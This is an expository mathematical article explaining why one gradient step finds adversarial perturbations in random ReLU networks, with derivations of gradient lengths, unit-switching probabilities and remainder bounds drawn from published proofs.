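# Why small adversarial perturbations act almost linearly on random ReLU networks

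## Random ReLU networks and the question of linear response

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a neural network's input that is much smaller than the input itself but still changes the network's answer. In the usual example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it as a different animal after someone adds a pattern too faint for a human to notice. Researchers have been asking since 2013 why such perturbations exist and why simple procedures find them so easily. One answer is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. The output moves by nearly the amount that the slope at the starting point predicts, and when the input has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, a short step along the slope adds up to a large change in the output. Mathematicians have proved versions of this answer for networks with random weights.

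### The model

A network takes an input x of d numbers (for a grey image, one per pixel) and feeds it to a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, called its pre-activation, and applies a fixed function to it. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, t), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active if its pre-activation is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The network then combines the units' outputs into one number, whose sign determines which of two classes the input is assigned to.

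Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the version with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_l max(0, w_l·x)

The sum runs over the k hidden units, where k is the network's width. Each w_l is a vector of d weights, and w_l·x is its inner product with the input. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so w_l has distribution N(0, I/d). Each a_l is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is any fixed vector of length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Only the weights are random, so the setup doesn't depend on how the data are distributed.

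These constants keep every signal in the network at order 1, however large d and k become. A pre-activation w_l·x is a sum of d independent Gaussian terms whose variances add to ‖x‖²/d = 1, so it is a standard Gaussian. The output sums k terms of random sign, so the sum has size about √k, which the factor 1/√k cancels. Since max(0, t)² averages 1/2 for a standard Gaussian t, the output has variance 1/2 and a typical size of about 0.7. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) describes the variance 1/d as standard in both theory and practice.

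The length of x hardly matters for a ReLU network without bias terms, because doubling x doubles f(x) and doesn't change its sign. Other activation functions lack this property. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give the example of max(0, t − 1). If x is much shorter than √d, every pre-activation is below the threshold of 1, so all units output zero and a small perturbation has no effect.

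The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the d input coordinates. (In training, the word usually means derivatives with respect to the weights, which stay fixed here.) It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. For this network it is a sum over the active units only:

∇f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_l w_l, over all l with w_l·x > 0

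Each w_l has length close to 1 and about half the units are active, so the squared length of the gradient averages 1/2. The output's magnitude and the gradient's length are therefore both of order 1. If the gradient stayed the same along the way, a step of length about 1 up or down the gradient would bring the output to zero. This step is small compared with x, which has length √d, when d is large.

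In this setting an adversarial perturbation is a vector δ, of length r much smaller than √d, for which f(x+δ) and f(x) have opposite signs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds two conditions that matter in applications: the classifier must label x correctly, and a "ground-truth" classifier, standing in for a human judge, must put x and x+δ in the same class. A random network has not been fitted to any true labels, so the theory requires only the change of sign.

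Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes. Experimenters often bound the largest change to any one pixel instead. Another option is to count the changed pixels, but Daniely and Schacham object that this doesn't limit how much each pixel changes. They point out that, in a linear classifier with ordinary scaling, flipping the answer by changing only a few coordinates requires changing at least one of them by order √d, far outside the range of a legitimate image.

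### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The argument relies mostly on the fact that, in high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any vector fixed in advance. If u is a unit vector in a uniformly random direction and v is a fixed vector, we can rotate the coordinate system so that v lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between u and v is then the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in magnitude.

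In three dimensions the typical cosine is 0.58, which is far from perpendicular. In 784 dimensions it is 1/28, or 0.036. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) credits Borel with the sharper result that the deviation from a right angle, multiplied by √d, approaches a standard Gaussian variable as d grows. When d = 784, the angle has a standard deviation of about two degrees, so 95 per cent of random directions lie between 86 and 94 degrees from the fixed vector. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the corresponding laws for all the pairwise angles among many random vectors, including the smallest and largest angles. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) treats near-perpendicularity as perhaps the most valuable fact about random vectors in high dimensions.

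The condition that v is fixed in advance matters because an adversary sees u before choosing v and can pick v = u, which makes the cosine 1.

### A linear classifier with 784 inputs

Consider a classifier with no hidden units, which outputs w·x and decides by its sign. Let d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, and draw w from N(0, I/784). Then w has length close to 1 and x has length 28. Their inner product is a standard Gaussian variable, typically far below its possible maximum of about 28, because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose it equals 1.

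The inputs with output zero form a hyperplane, and x lies at distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from it, here about 1. The shortest path across the hyperplane runs opposite to w, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves that a step slightly longer than this distance flips the output's sign. A perturbation of length about 1 is therefore enough to change the classification of an input of length 28. If each pixel has size 1, this perturbation changes it by about 0.036. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has about 150,000 input numbers, the same calculation gives a perturbation of about 0.25% of the input's length.

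Random noise of the same length barely changes the output. When the perturbation points against w, each coordinate moves the output in the same direction by about 1/784, so all 784 together move it by about 1. With random noise, the coordinates' effects are similar in size but random in sign, so they mostly cancel and leave a change of about 1/28. Noise would need a length of about 28, as long as the image, to move the output by 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, regard the adding up of the coordinates' effects as the defining feature of adversarial noise.

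An adversary can't expect to succeed with a perturbation much shorter than length 1. The distance to the hyperplane is roughly the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, so it is below 0.1 for only 8 per cent of draws of w. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use this example to argue that ‖x‖/√d is essentially the smallest order of perturbation an adversary can hope for, and it is the benchmark for the theorems about random networks.

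### The linearity hypothesis

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples but did not think of them as a linear effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for them with L-BFGS, an iterative optimisation method, and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They tested one network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Adversarial distortion averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while Gaussian noise of size 0.3, five times larger, produced errors on 5 per cent of them.

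The same experiments gave some evidence against the pocket explanation. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layer and so cannot have pockets, failed at an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same figure.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded that linearity is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They argued that designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and that such networks inherit the weakness of linear classifiers. They calculated that if each pixel changes by at most ε, the output of a linear unit can change by ε times the number of inputs, d, times the average size of a weight, and they took this to grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later corrected the growth rate to √d, because typical weights shrink like 1/√d, as in the model above.

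If a network is nearly linear, an attacker should need only a single gradient computation, not an iterative search. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this prediction with their "fast gradient sign method", which moves every pixel by ε, in one step, in the direction that raises the network's training loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method produced error rates of 99.9 per cent in a linear classifier and 89.4 per cent in a maxout network, whose units, like ReLUs, are piecewise linear. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it produced an error rate of 87 per cent in a convolutional maxout network.

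This is good evidence that the gradient at the starting point gives a damaging direction. It is weaker evidence for linearity, because a quarter of the full pixel range is a large step and an error rate only measures how often inputs are misclassified. The output could have curved well away from the straight line that the gradient predicts and still been wrong.

### Why the linear calculation ought to fail

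Each hidden unit of a ReLU network switches between active and inactive on a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. Because the network has no bias terms, f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x exactly, so at x it coincides with a linear classifier with weight vector w = ∇f(x). As long as x+δ stays in the same region, the calculation for the linear classifier still applies, and the distance to a sign change is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves the ReLU version under this condition, assuming that the nearest neighbouring region is farther away than the length of the step.

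The condition fails badly for a random network of any reasonable width. In the one-layer model, x lies at a distance of about |w_l·x| from the hyperplane of unit l, and the smallest of k such distances averages roughly 1.25/k. With 1,000 hidden units that is about 0.001, while the flip requires a step of length about 1. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found the same inverse law in deeper networks with 784 inputs, where the distance to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n for n hidden units. They also proved that the average number of regions along a fixed line segment grows in proportion to the number of units. Widening the network therefore makes the regions smaller without shortening the step needed for the flip.

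The gradient ∇f jumps at every boundary. It gains the vector a_l w_l/√k, of length about 1/√k, when unit l switches on, and loses it when the unit switches off. A bound on the second derivative, the usual way to judge a linear approximation, does not help here because the second derivative is zero inside each region and does not exist on the boundaries.

Over long distances the network is not linear. A linear function would satisfy f(−x) = −f(x), but in the random ReLU network the units active at −x are exactly those inactive at x, and the two outputs are uncorrelated. The gradient's prediction is exact for steps shorter than about 1/k but useless at −x, a distance of 2√d away. The adversarial step has length of order 1, which lies between these distances, and nothing so far determines whether the linear approximation still holds there.

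Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues on trained image classifiers and found evidence against it. The straight line from an image to its one-step adversarial counterpart crossed many linear regions, and the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250 per cent on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur also noted that the hypothesis doesn't require the step to stay within one linear region, only that the gradient stay roughly constant across the regions the step crosses. Bubeck and colleagues proved this weaker condition for random networks over a wide range of widths, and concluded that one gradient step suffices to find an adversarial example.

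### Why random weights

Training starts from random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) lists Gaussian matrices of this kind, along with random orthogonal ones, among the standard choices for initial weights, so a theorem about random networks describes real networks before training. Mathematicians can also analyse random networks exactly. Which units are active at x depends only on the pre-activations w_l·x, and the part of each w_l perpendicular to x is independent of those numbers, so knowing which units are active doesn't change its distribution. Most of the calculations in this field use that independence.

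Daniely and Schacham argue that if most choices of weights admit adversarial perturbations, we should expect such perturbations unless something restricts the weights or the inputs. That is a fair default, but training does restrict the weights. It selects them by how they perform on data, destroys the independence on which the proofs rely, and may well end at one of the few exceptions that a statement about "most" networks permits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved their √d law for networks at initialisation and relied on experiments for everything after it. A proof about random weights shows that small adversarial perturbations can arise without any help from the data or the training procedure, but experiments are needed to determine whether they arise in the same way in a trained network.

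## Why one gradient step is enough if the gradient barely changes

Bubeck and colleagues deduce the success of a single gradient step from three premises about the network near a fixed input x. For a random ReLU network with one hidden layer, each holds with high probability over the weights:

- Bounded output: |f(x)| is at most of order 1.
- Steep gradient: ‖∇f(x)‖ is at least of order 1.
- Steady gradient: for every δ no longer than the step, the gradient change ‖∇f(x+δ) − ∇f(x)‖ is small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖.

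A step of length of order 1, roughly 1/√d of the input's length, therefore flips the sign of the output. This argument would also apply to a trained network that satisfied the premises, since the randomness of the weights is used only to prove them. Bounded output and steep gradient concern a single point fixed in advance, and both are proved below with standard probability. Steady gradient concerns a whole ball of points around x. Most of the work in the published proofs goes into showing this, and a later section follows those proofs.

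### From the premises to the flip

Suppose f(x) is positive, so that the gradient step x + η∇f(x) has a negative η. If the gradient stayed constant, the output would change by the linear term s = η‖∇f(x)‖². To find the actual change, let g(t) = f(x + tη∇f(x)) be the output a fraction t of the way along the step. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = η ∇f(x) · ∇f(x + tη∇f(x))

Now write the gradient at the intermediate point as ∇f(x) plus its difference from ∇f(x). The ∇f(x) part contributes s at every t. The difference contributes an inner product whose size is at most |η|‖∇f(x)‖ times the gradient change. Let G be the largest gradient change at any point within the step's length of x. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives the inequality that appears as Lemma 1 in the first version of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues:

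|f(x + η∇f(x)) − (f(x) + s)| ≤ |s| · G/‖∇f(x)‖

The left side is the size of the remainder, so the ratio of the remainder to the linear term is at most the relative change in the gradient.

The kinks of the ReLU do no harm here, because along any straight segment the output is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces, so integrating its slope recovers its change. (The lemma as stated covers every continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too generous. The Cantor staircase climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. No ReLU network behaves like that.)

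How much gradient change can the argument tolerate? Write q for G/‖∇f(x)‖. After the step the output is at most f(x) − |s|(1 − q), so the sign flips once the step is longer than

|f(x)| / (‖∇f(x)‖(1 − q))

The step must be 11 per cent longer than the linear prediction when q = 1/10, 50 per cent longer when q = 1/3, and twice as long when q = 1/2. Any q below 1 works if it holds over the whole lengthened step, and the values in the published proofs are chosen for convenience. The first version of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues allows the gradient to change by one tenth of the lower bound on its length, and the published version allows half. Daniely and Mehalel, who treat convolutional networks, allow a third. They bound |f(x)| by a and choose a step that would lower the output by 2a if the gradient stayed constant. The change in the gradient removes at most a third of that decrease, so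 the output falls by at least 4a/3 and ends at −a/3 or below.

For typical values in the one-layer model, say an output of 0.7 and a gradient of length 0.7, the linear prediction reaches zero at distance 1. After a step of length 1.5, the linear prediction is −0.35. The step flips the output's sign as long as the gradient change stays below 0.23 everywhere within 1.5 of x.

The same integration works for a perturbation in any direction. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) bounds the remainder for any δ by ‖δ‖ times the largest gradient change within distance ‖δ‖. Therefore, no δ can move the output by more than ‖δ‖(‖∇f(x)‖ + G), and every adversarial perturbation has length at least |f(x)|/(‖∇f(x)‖(1 + q)). If q is 1/10, the shortest one lies between 0.91 and 1.11 times the linear prediction, so searching other directions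 gains very little.

A weaker version of this limit holds even if the gradient changes. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, recall their earlier result that, for networks with one hidden layer of any width, the steepest slope anywhere in the input space is of the same order as the gradient at a fixed input. In the scaling used here both are of order 1, so no successful perturbation can be of smaller order than |f(x)|, however the adversary finds it.

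### The size of the output at a fixed input

The output's variance is exactly 1/2 at every width, because the independent signs a_l make the products of different units' terms average to zero. By itself this gives only a weak guarantee. By Chebyshev's inequality, |f(x)| exceeds 7.1 with probability at most 1 per cent. Bernstein's inequality does better by using the higher moments too. It applies to a sum of k independent terms with mean zero whose large values are rare enough, and it shows that the sum exceeds √(2σ²k log(1/γ)) + c log(1/γ) with probability at most γ. Here σ² bounds the variance of one term, and c measures how large the rare extreme terms can get. Bubeck and colleagues apply it with σ = c = 1. If Λ stands for log(2/γ), their bound on the output, which fails with probability at most γ, is

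|f(x)| ≤ √(2Λ) + Λ√(2/k)

For 1,000 hidden units, this is 3.5 at a failure probability of 1 per cent and 6.0 at one in a million, compared with 707 from Chebyshev's inequality in the latter case. Chebyshev's inequality would be enough for the argument at a single input. The improvement is essential in the proof that the gradient is steady, which has to cover exponentially many points at once and so needs a tiny failure probability at each.

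### The length of the gradient

The gradient is a sum over active units, and this creates a difficulty. Active units are the ones whose weight vectors lean towards x, so one can't treat their weights as fresh Gaussian draws. The way round it is to split each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x:

w_l = (w_l·x) x/d + p_l

Since p_l is independent of w_l·x, we can fix all k pre-activations, and therefore which units are active, without changing the distribution of the vectors p_l.

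If m units are active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to x is 1/√k times a sum of m independent Gaussian vectors, whose random signs don't change the sum's distribution. Each of its d − 1 coordinates has variance m/(kd), so its squared length is close to m/k, which is close to 1/2. The part along x is exactly f(x)x/d, which has length |f(x)|/√d. With 784 inputs, that is about 0.025, compared with about 0.7 for the perpendicular part. Montanari and Wu use the same decomposition for general activation functions and extend it to the output after the step, which lets them treat networks of any width.

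With d = 784 and k = 1,000, the gradient's length at a single point is 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, calculated from the distributions of m and of the Gaussian part. The general bound of Bubeck and colleagues uses Bernstein's inequality for the number of active units and a similar tail bound for the length of a Gaussian vector. It guarantees a length of at least 0.35 with probability 99 per cent, which is about half the typical length.

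Bartlett and colleagues also handle the active units in a second way, which gives a sharper result for ReLU networks. An active unit's weight vector is a Gaussian vector restricted to the half-space where w·x > 0. Multiplying it by the random sign a_l makes both half-spaces equally likely, so a_l w_l has the full Gaussian distribution N(0, I/d). The gradient therefore has exactly the distribution it would have if independent coin flips, rather than the weights, determined which units are active. In particular, its direction is uniformly random. Their argument applies to networks of any depth without biases, and Dirksen and colleagues extended it to random biases with symmetric distributions.

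### The needed step as a cosine

Without biases, the network satisfies the identity already used to compare it with a linear classifier:

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

Deeper networks satisfy the same identity if they have no biases. In such a network, f(tx) = t f(x) for every positive t, and differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives ∇f(x) · x = f(x).

By this identity, the linear prediction |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ for the distance to a sign change equals ‖x‖·|cos φ|, where φ is the angle between the input and the gradient. An adversary therefore needs a step |cos φ| times as long as the input. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) call ‖x‖·|cos φ| the alignment of input and gradient in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, and they prove that it equals the linearised distance to the decision boundary for classifiers whose outputs scale with the input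 in this way. A nearly linear network without biases can resist small perturbations at x only if its gradient has a large component along x.

In a random network, the gradient's direction is uniformly random, so the cosine of its angle φ with the input has standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 784 and an input of length 28, the linear prediction reaches zero within a distance of 0.67 (2.4 per cent of the input's length) in half of all random networks, within 1.96 (7 per cent) in 95 per cent of them, and within 2.6 in 99 per cent. Dividing the guaranteed bound on the output, 3.5, by the guaranteed bound on the gradient, 0.35, gives a distance of 10. The cosine predicts actual distances better, but the cruder bounds are good enough for a theorem about orders of magnitude.

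The distribution of the cosine does not depend on the width k, so a network with ten hidden units and one with ten million have the same predicted distance to a sign change (unless no unit is active, which has probability 1/1,024 with ten units). Width can affect only the accuracy of this prediction, which depends on how much the gradient changes.

The identity no longer holds when the network has biases. Etmann and colleagues show that a ReLU network with biases instead satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + Σ b_j ∂f/∂b_j, with one term for each bias b_j. The extra sum can put the boundary farther away than the cosine suggests, by at most the sum's absolute value divided by ‖∇f(x)‖. Bubeck and colleagues note that their theorems still hold with biases. One can treat a bias as the weight on an extra input coordinate with a constant value, and then remove from the gradient step the component that would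 change this coordinate, which eliminates only one direction out of many.

### A gradient that stays large and a gradient that stays the same

Before the result on single steps, Daniely and Schacham proved that gradient flow finds adversarial perturbations in networks whose layers narrow rapidly. Gradient flow is the continuous version of taking many tiny steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Along its path, the output moves toward zero at a rate of ‖∇f‖ per unit of distance. If |f(x)| is at most a, and ‖∇f‖ is at least c everywhere within a distance a/c of x, the output reaches zero within that distance, however much the gradient changes direction. So Daniely and Schacham only had to show that ‖∇f‖ is bounded below near x, and they never compare the gradients at two points.

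A straight step needs more, as an example with two inputs and one ReLU shows:

f(u, v) = 1 − u − v/2 + (5/4) max(0, u − 0.1)

At the origin the output is 1 and the gradient is (−1, −1/2), so a gradient step goes in the direction (1, 1/2). When u reaches 0.1, the output has fallen to 0.875 and the ReLU switches on. The gradient becomes (1/4, −1/2), which is perpendicular to the step, so lengthening the step leaves the output at 0.875. Yet the gradient is never shorter than 0.56. Taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one gives a path that zigzags along the crease at u = 0.1 while v grows, and the output reaches zero near v = 1.8. The lemma gives no guarantee for the straight step here because the gradient changes by 1.25, which is more than its original length of 1.12.

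A steady gradient stays large, since its length can't fall below (1 − q)‖∇f(x)‖, but the example shows that a gradient can stay large without being steady. An iterative attack can therefore succeed even when the gradient turns a great deal, so its success is poor evidence that a network is nearly linear. A single step that changes the output by about the predicted amount is much better evidence.

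The steady-gradient premise is stronger than a straight step requires. The formula for g′(t) involves only the component of the later gradients along ∇f(x), and only at points on the segment. Montanari and Wu work with this weaker condition. Bubeck and colleagues control the whole gradient throughout a ball because the direction of the step depends on the same weights as the function, so they can't treat it as fixed in advance.

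### One direction for most inputs

The gradient step has to be computed separately for each input. Bubeck and colleagues observe that their theorem for ReLU networks would also hold for a step in the direction Σ a_l w_l, summed over all hidden units, active or not, which depends on the weights but not on the input x. The step in this direction has to be longer. They do not say by how much, but a short calculation gives a factor of about √2.

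Let v = (1/√k) Σ a_l w_l. The active units contribute ∇f(x) to this sum, and the inactive units contribute another vector h of about the same length, 0.71. By the coin-flip argument, h and ∇f(x) point in independent random directions, so in high dimension they are nearly perpendicular. The length of v is then close to 1, and v makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the gradient. Moving a distance r along v changes the output by about r/2, compared with about 0.71r along the gradient. To change the output by 0.7, an adversary needs a step of length 1.4 along v or 1.0 along the gradient.

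The reason one direction can serve so many inputs is that a good part of a random ReLU network really is linear. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the output splits into two terms:

f(x) = (v·x)/2 + (1/(2√k)) Σ a_l |w_l·x|

The term (v·x)/2 is an ordinary linear classifier. The sum of absolute values takes the same value at x and −x. Both terms have variance 1/4, so they contribute equally to the output's variance. A step along v changes the linear term at its full rate and, to first order, leaves the other almost unchanged. The gradient step uses the local slope of both terms, which gives it its factor of √2.

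Subtracting a multiple of v lowers the output, so it flips only inputs with a positive output, and those with a negative output need the opposite perturbation. The length needed also varies between inputs. If the linear prediction holds, subtracting 2v lowers the output by about 1, which is enough to flip the sign in about 84 per cent of random networks that give x a positive output. Bubeck and colleagues relate this direction to the "universal" perturbations found in experiments, which carry over to both new inputs and new networks. Their construction accounts only for the transfer between inputs, because a second random network has its own v, nearly perpendicular to the first, and a perturbation built for one network would affect the other hardly more than random noise would.

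## Hidden units that switch on or off, and the error they cause

The argument for a single gradient step still needs a proof that the gradient hardly changes along the step. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient changes only when a hidden unit switches, so the proof depends on how many units switch and how large an error each causes. When δ doesn't depend on the weights, both quantities have exact formulas that can be derived with little more than plane geometry.

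### The exact remainder

Take one hidden unit with weight vector w. Its pre-activation is w·x before the step and w·(x+δ) after it. The linear term assumes that the unit keeps its state, so that an active unit's output changes by w·δ and an inactive unit's output stays at zero. If the unit doesn't switch, this is exactly what happens, and the unit contributes nothing to the remainder. Two cases are left:

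- Off to on: w·x is negative and w·(x+δ) is positive. The linear term allows for no change, but the output rises from 0 to w·(x+δ). The error is w·(x+δ).
- On to off: w·x is positive and w·(x+δ) is negative. The output falls from w·x to 0, a change of −w·x, where the linear term has w·δ. The error is −w·x − w·δ = −w·(x+δ), which is a positive number.

Both errors equal |w·(x+δ)|. Suppose a unit has pre-activation −0.01 and the step adds 0.04. Its output becomes 0.03, although the gradient predicted 0. If the pre-activation is 0.01 and the step subtracts 0.04, the gradient predicts an output of −0.03, which no ReLU can produce, and the true output of 0 is again 0.03 too high. Adding up the units with their output weights gives

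f(x+δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ = (1/√k) Σ a_l |w_l·(x+δ)|, over all l that switch

This formula is exact for every δ, however large, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the weights. Before multiplication by a_l, no error is negative, because max(0, t) is convex and so never falls below its tangent lines. The errors can therefore cancel only when their signs a_l differ.

The identity f(x) = ∇f(x)·x gives the same remainder in another form:

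f(x+δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ = (∇f(x+δ) − ∇f(x))·(x+δ)

The error stays small, even though x+δ has length about √d and could turn a small gradient change into a large error. A unit that has just switched has a pre-activation close to zero, so its weight vector is almost perpendicular to x+δ, and so is its contribution to the gradient change.

### How often a unit switches

A unit switches only if the step δ moves its pre-activation w·x across zero. For a step of length r in d dimensions, the change w·δ is Gaussian with standard deviation r/√d, which is 0.036 when r = 1 and d = 784. The pre-activation itself has standard deviation 1, so only the few units whose pre-activations are near zero have a real chance of switching.

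The exact probability depends only on θ, the angle between x and x+δ. Consider the plane that contains the origin, x and x+δ. The part of w perpendicular to this plane affects neither pre-activation, and the part inside the plane points in a uniformly random direction. The two pre-activations have opposite signs exactly when that direction falls into one of two opposite wedges, each with an opening angle of θ. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so

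P(a unit switches) = θ/π

The formula is well known outside the study of neural networks. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois prove it by the same reduction to a plane, for an algorithm that uses a random hyperplane to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups. *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) states it as the expected fraction of random hyperplanes that separate two points. It also appears in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011), which studies functions that measure how similarly a very wide random network responds to two inputs. The simplest of these is 1 − θ/π, the probability that a unit active at one input is also active at the other.

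If δ is perpendicular to x, then tan θ = r/√d, so θ ≈ r/√d for short steps. This is close to the worst case, because no δ of length r can turn the input through an angle whose sine exceeds r/√d. It is also the typical case, because a random direction and the gradient of a random network are both nearly perpendicular to x. Lengthening x without turning it switches no units, because every switching hyperplane in a network without biases passes through the origin, and a ray from the origin never crosses one. For this reason, Hanin and Rolnick gave their networks tiny random biases when they counted regions along lines through the origin.

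The proof by Bubeck and colleagues uses a cruder estimate. A switch requires |w·δ| ≥ |w·x|, and they bound the probability of this by r√(2 log(d)/d) + 1/d. For d = 784 and r = 1 the bound is 0.13, whereas θ/π is 0.0114. The estimate loses a factor of two by ignoring the direction of the change, which pushes the pre-activation away from zero half the time. The rest of the gap comes from allowing for an unusually large value of w·δ. Apart from the logarithm, the bound shrinks with dimension at the correct rate, which is enough for a theorem about orders of magnitude.

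### Small errors with random signs

When a unit switches, its pre-activation crosses zero as it moves from w·x to w·(x+δ). The distance it moves past zero, |w·(x+δ)|, must therefore be smaller than the total change, |w·δ|. A small perturbation changes every pre-activation only a little, so few units switch, and those that do cause only small errors.

For a δ that doesn't depend on the weights, the signs a_l are independent of which units switch and of how far they overshoot. The remainder then has mean zero. Products of different units' errors also average to zero, so the variance of the remainder is just the average squared error of one unit, counting units that don't switch as zero. (The factor 1/k from squaring 1/√k cancels the number of units.)

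That average comes from the same picture of wedges in a plane. Let ρ be the length of the part of w inside the plane, so that ρ² averages 2/d. If this part makes an angle α with the line perpendicular to x+δ, then |w·(x+δ)| = ρ‖x+δ‖ sin α, and the unit has switched if α lies between 0 and θ on the appropriate side of the line. Averaging over both wedges gives

Var(remainder) = (2/d) ‖x+δ‖² (1/π) ∫₀^θ sin²α dα = (‖x+δ‖²/(πd)) (θ − sin θ cos θ)

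For small angles, θ − sin θ cos θ is about 2θ³/3. With δ perpendicular to x, the variance becomes

Var(remainder) ≈ (2/(3π)) (r/√d)³

One of the three factors of r/√d is the probability of a switch, and the other two come from the squared error. The typical remainder is the square root of the variance, so it grows as the 3/2 power of the step length, while the linear term grows in proportion to the length. Halving the step therefore improves the linear approximation, but only by a factor of √2 in relative terms. (A function with bounded second derivatives would gain a factor of 2.)

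The exact variance formula can be checked at −x, where the angle is π and every unit has switched. The formula gives a variance of 1. The linear prediction there is −f(x), so the remainder is f(−x) + f(x), the sum of two uncorrelated outputs with variance 1/2 each, which also has variance 1. For perpendicular δ, a second check is to expand the square of the remainder and substitute 1 − θ/π and Cho and Saul's formula for the average product of two ReLU outputs, which is proportional to sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ. This gives the same variance as the exact formula.

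The random signs of the a_l keep the total error from growing with the width k. Doubling k doubles the number of switching units but divides each unit's contribution by √2, so the variance of the sum stays the same. If all the a_l were +1, the errors would add up instead of cancelling, and their sum would average about (√k/√(8π)) (r/√d)², which grows without limit as k increases.

The cancellation requires output weights of comparable size, so that a few units don't dominate the sum. It would work equally well if the a_l were Gaussian. If their distribution had infinite variance, the cancellation would fail and the variance calculation above would no longer make sense. Parhi, Bohra and colleagues (2024), in *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes*, study such heavy-tailed output weights and prove that the network can then stay non-Gaussian however wide it becomes.

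### The gradient change

After the whole step, the gradient has changed by the sum of the vectors a_l w_l/√k that it gained or lost at the switches, again with independent random signs. The cross terms average to zero as before, and the expected squared length of the change is the average of ‖w‖² over switching units multiplied by the probability of a switch. Since the length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its direction, and only the direction decides whether the unit switches, the average of ‖w‖² is 1 for these units too. Hence

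E‖∇f(x+δ) − ∇f(x)‖² = θ/π

This is exact at every width and for every fixed δ, perpendicular or not. The squared length of the gradient averages 1/2, so the typical relative change in the gradient is √(2θ/π), or about 0.8 (r/√d)^(1/2) for a short perpendicular step. For a fixed step length, this change shrinks only as d^(-1/4), so an input with 10,000 times as many coordinates makes it ten times smaller.

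Because the gradient's change scales with the square root of the distance moved, the ratio of change to distance grows without bound as the distance shrinks. For a smoothly varying gradient, this ratio would approach a finite limit. Cho and Saul found the same behaviour in the function 1 − θ/π, where the squared distance between the network's responses to two nearby inputs grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs, rather than to its square. They concluded that these responses do not form a smooth curved surface (a Riemannian manifold). For the same reason, the proof by Bubeck and colleagues has to treat the gradient's jumps separately at distances well below 1, the "microscopic scale".

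The single-step argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on how fast the gradient changes over tiny distances. Bartlett and colleagues state the weaker requirement it needs. The gradient may change by up to ε + φ(‖δ‖), where φ is an increasing function and ε is a constant that remains even for the shortest steps, provided the total is small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖. The constant ε allows for abrupt jumps, and in their bound it decreases with width. In the one-layer model, this is because a single switch changes the gradient by only about 1/√k.

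### An example with 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units

Take d = 784 and k = 10,000, and let δ be a vector of length r = 1 perpendicular to x. The calculation runs as follows:

- Angle: tan θ = 1/28, so θ = 0.0357, about two degrees.
- Switches: θ/π = 0.01136, so on average 114 of the 10,000 units switch, with a standard deviation of about 11.
- Gradient change: √0.01136 = 0.107, against a gradient length of 0.71. This is a relative change of 15 per cent.
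- Remainder: (2/(3π)) (1/28)³ = 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, whose square root is 0.0031.

The last figure follows from the sizes of the individual errors. A switching unit overshoots zero by 0.022 on average, which the factor 1/√k reduces to 0.00022. The 114 errors would add up to 0.025 if they all had the same sign, but with random signs they add up to 0.003.

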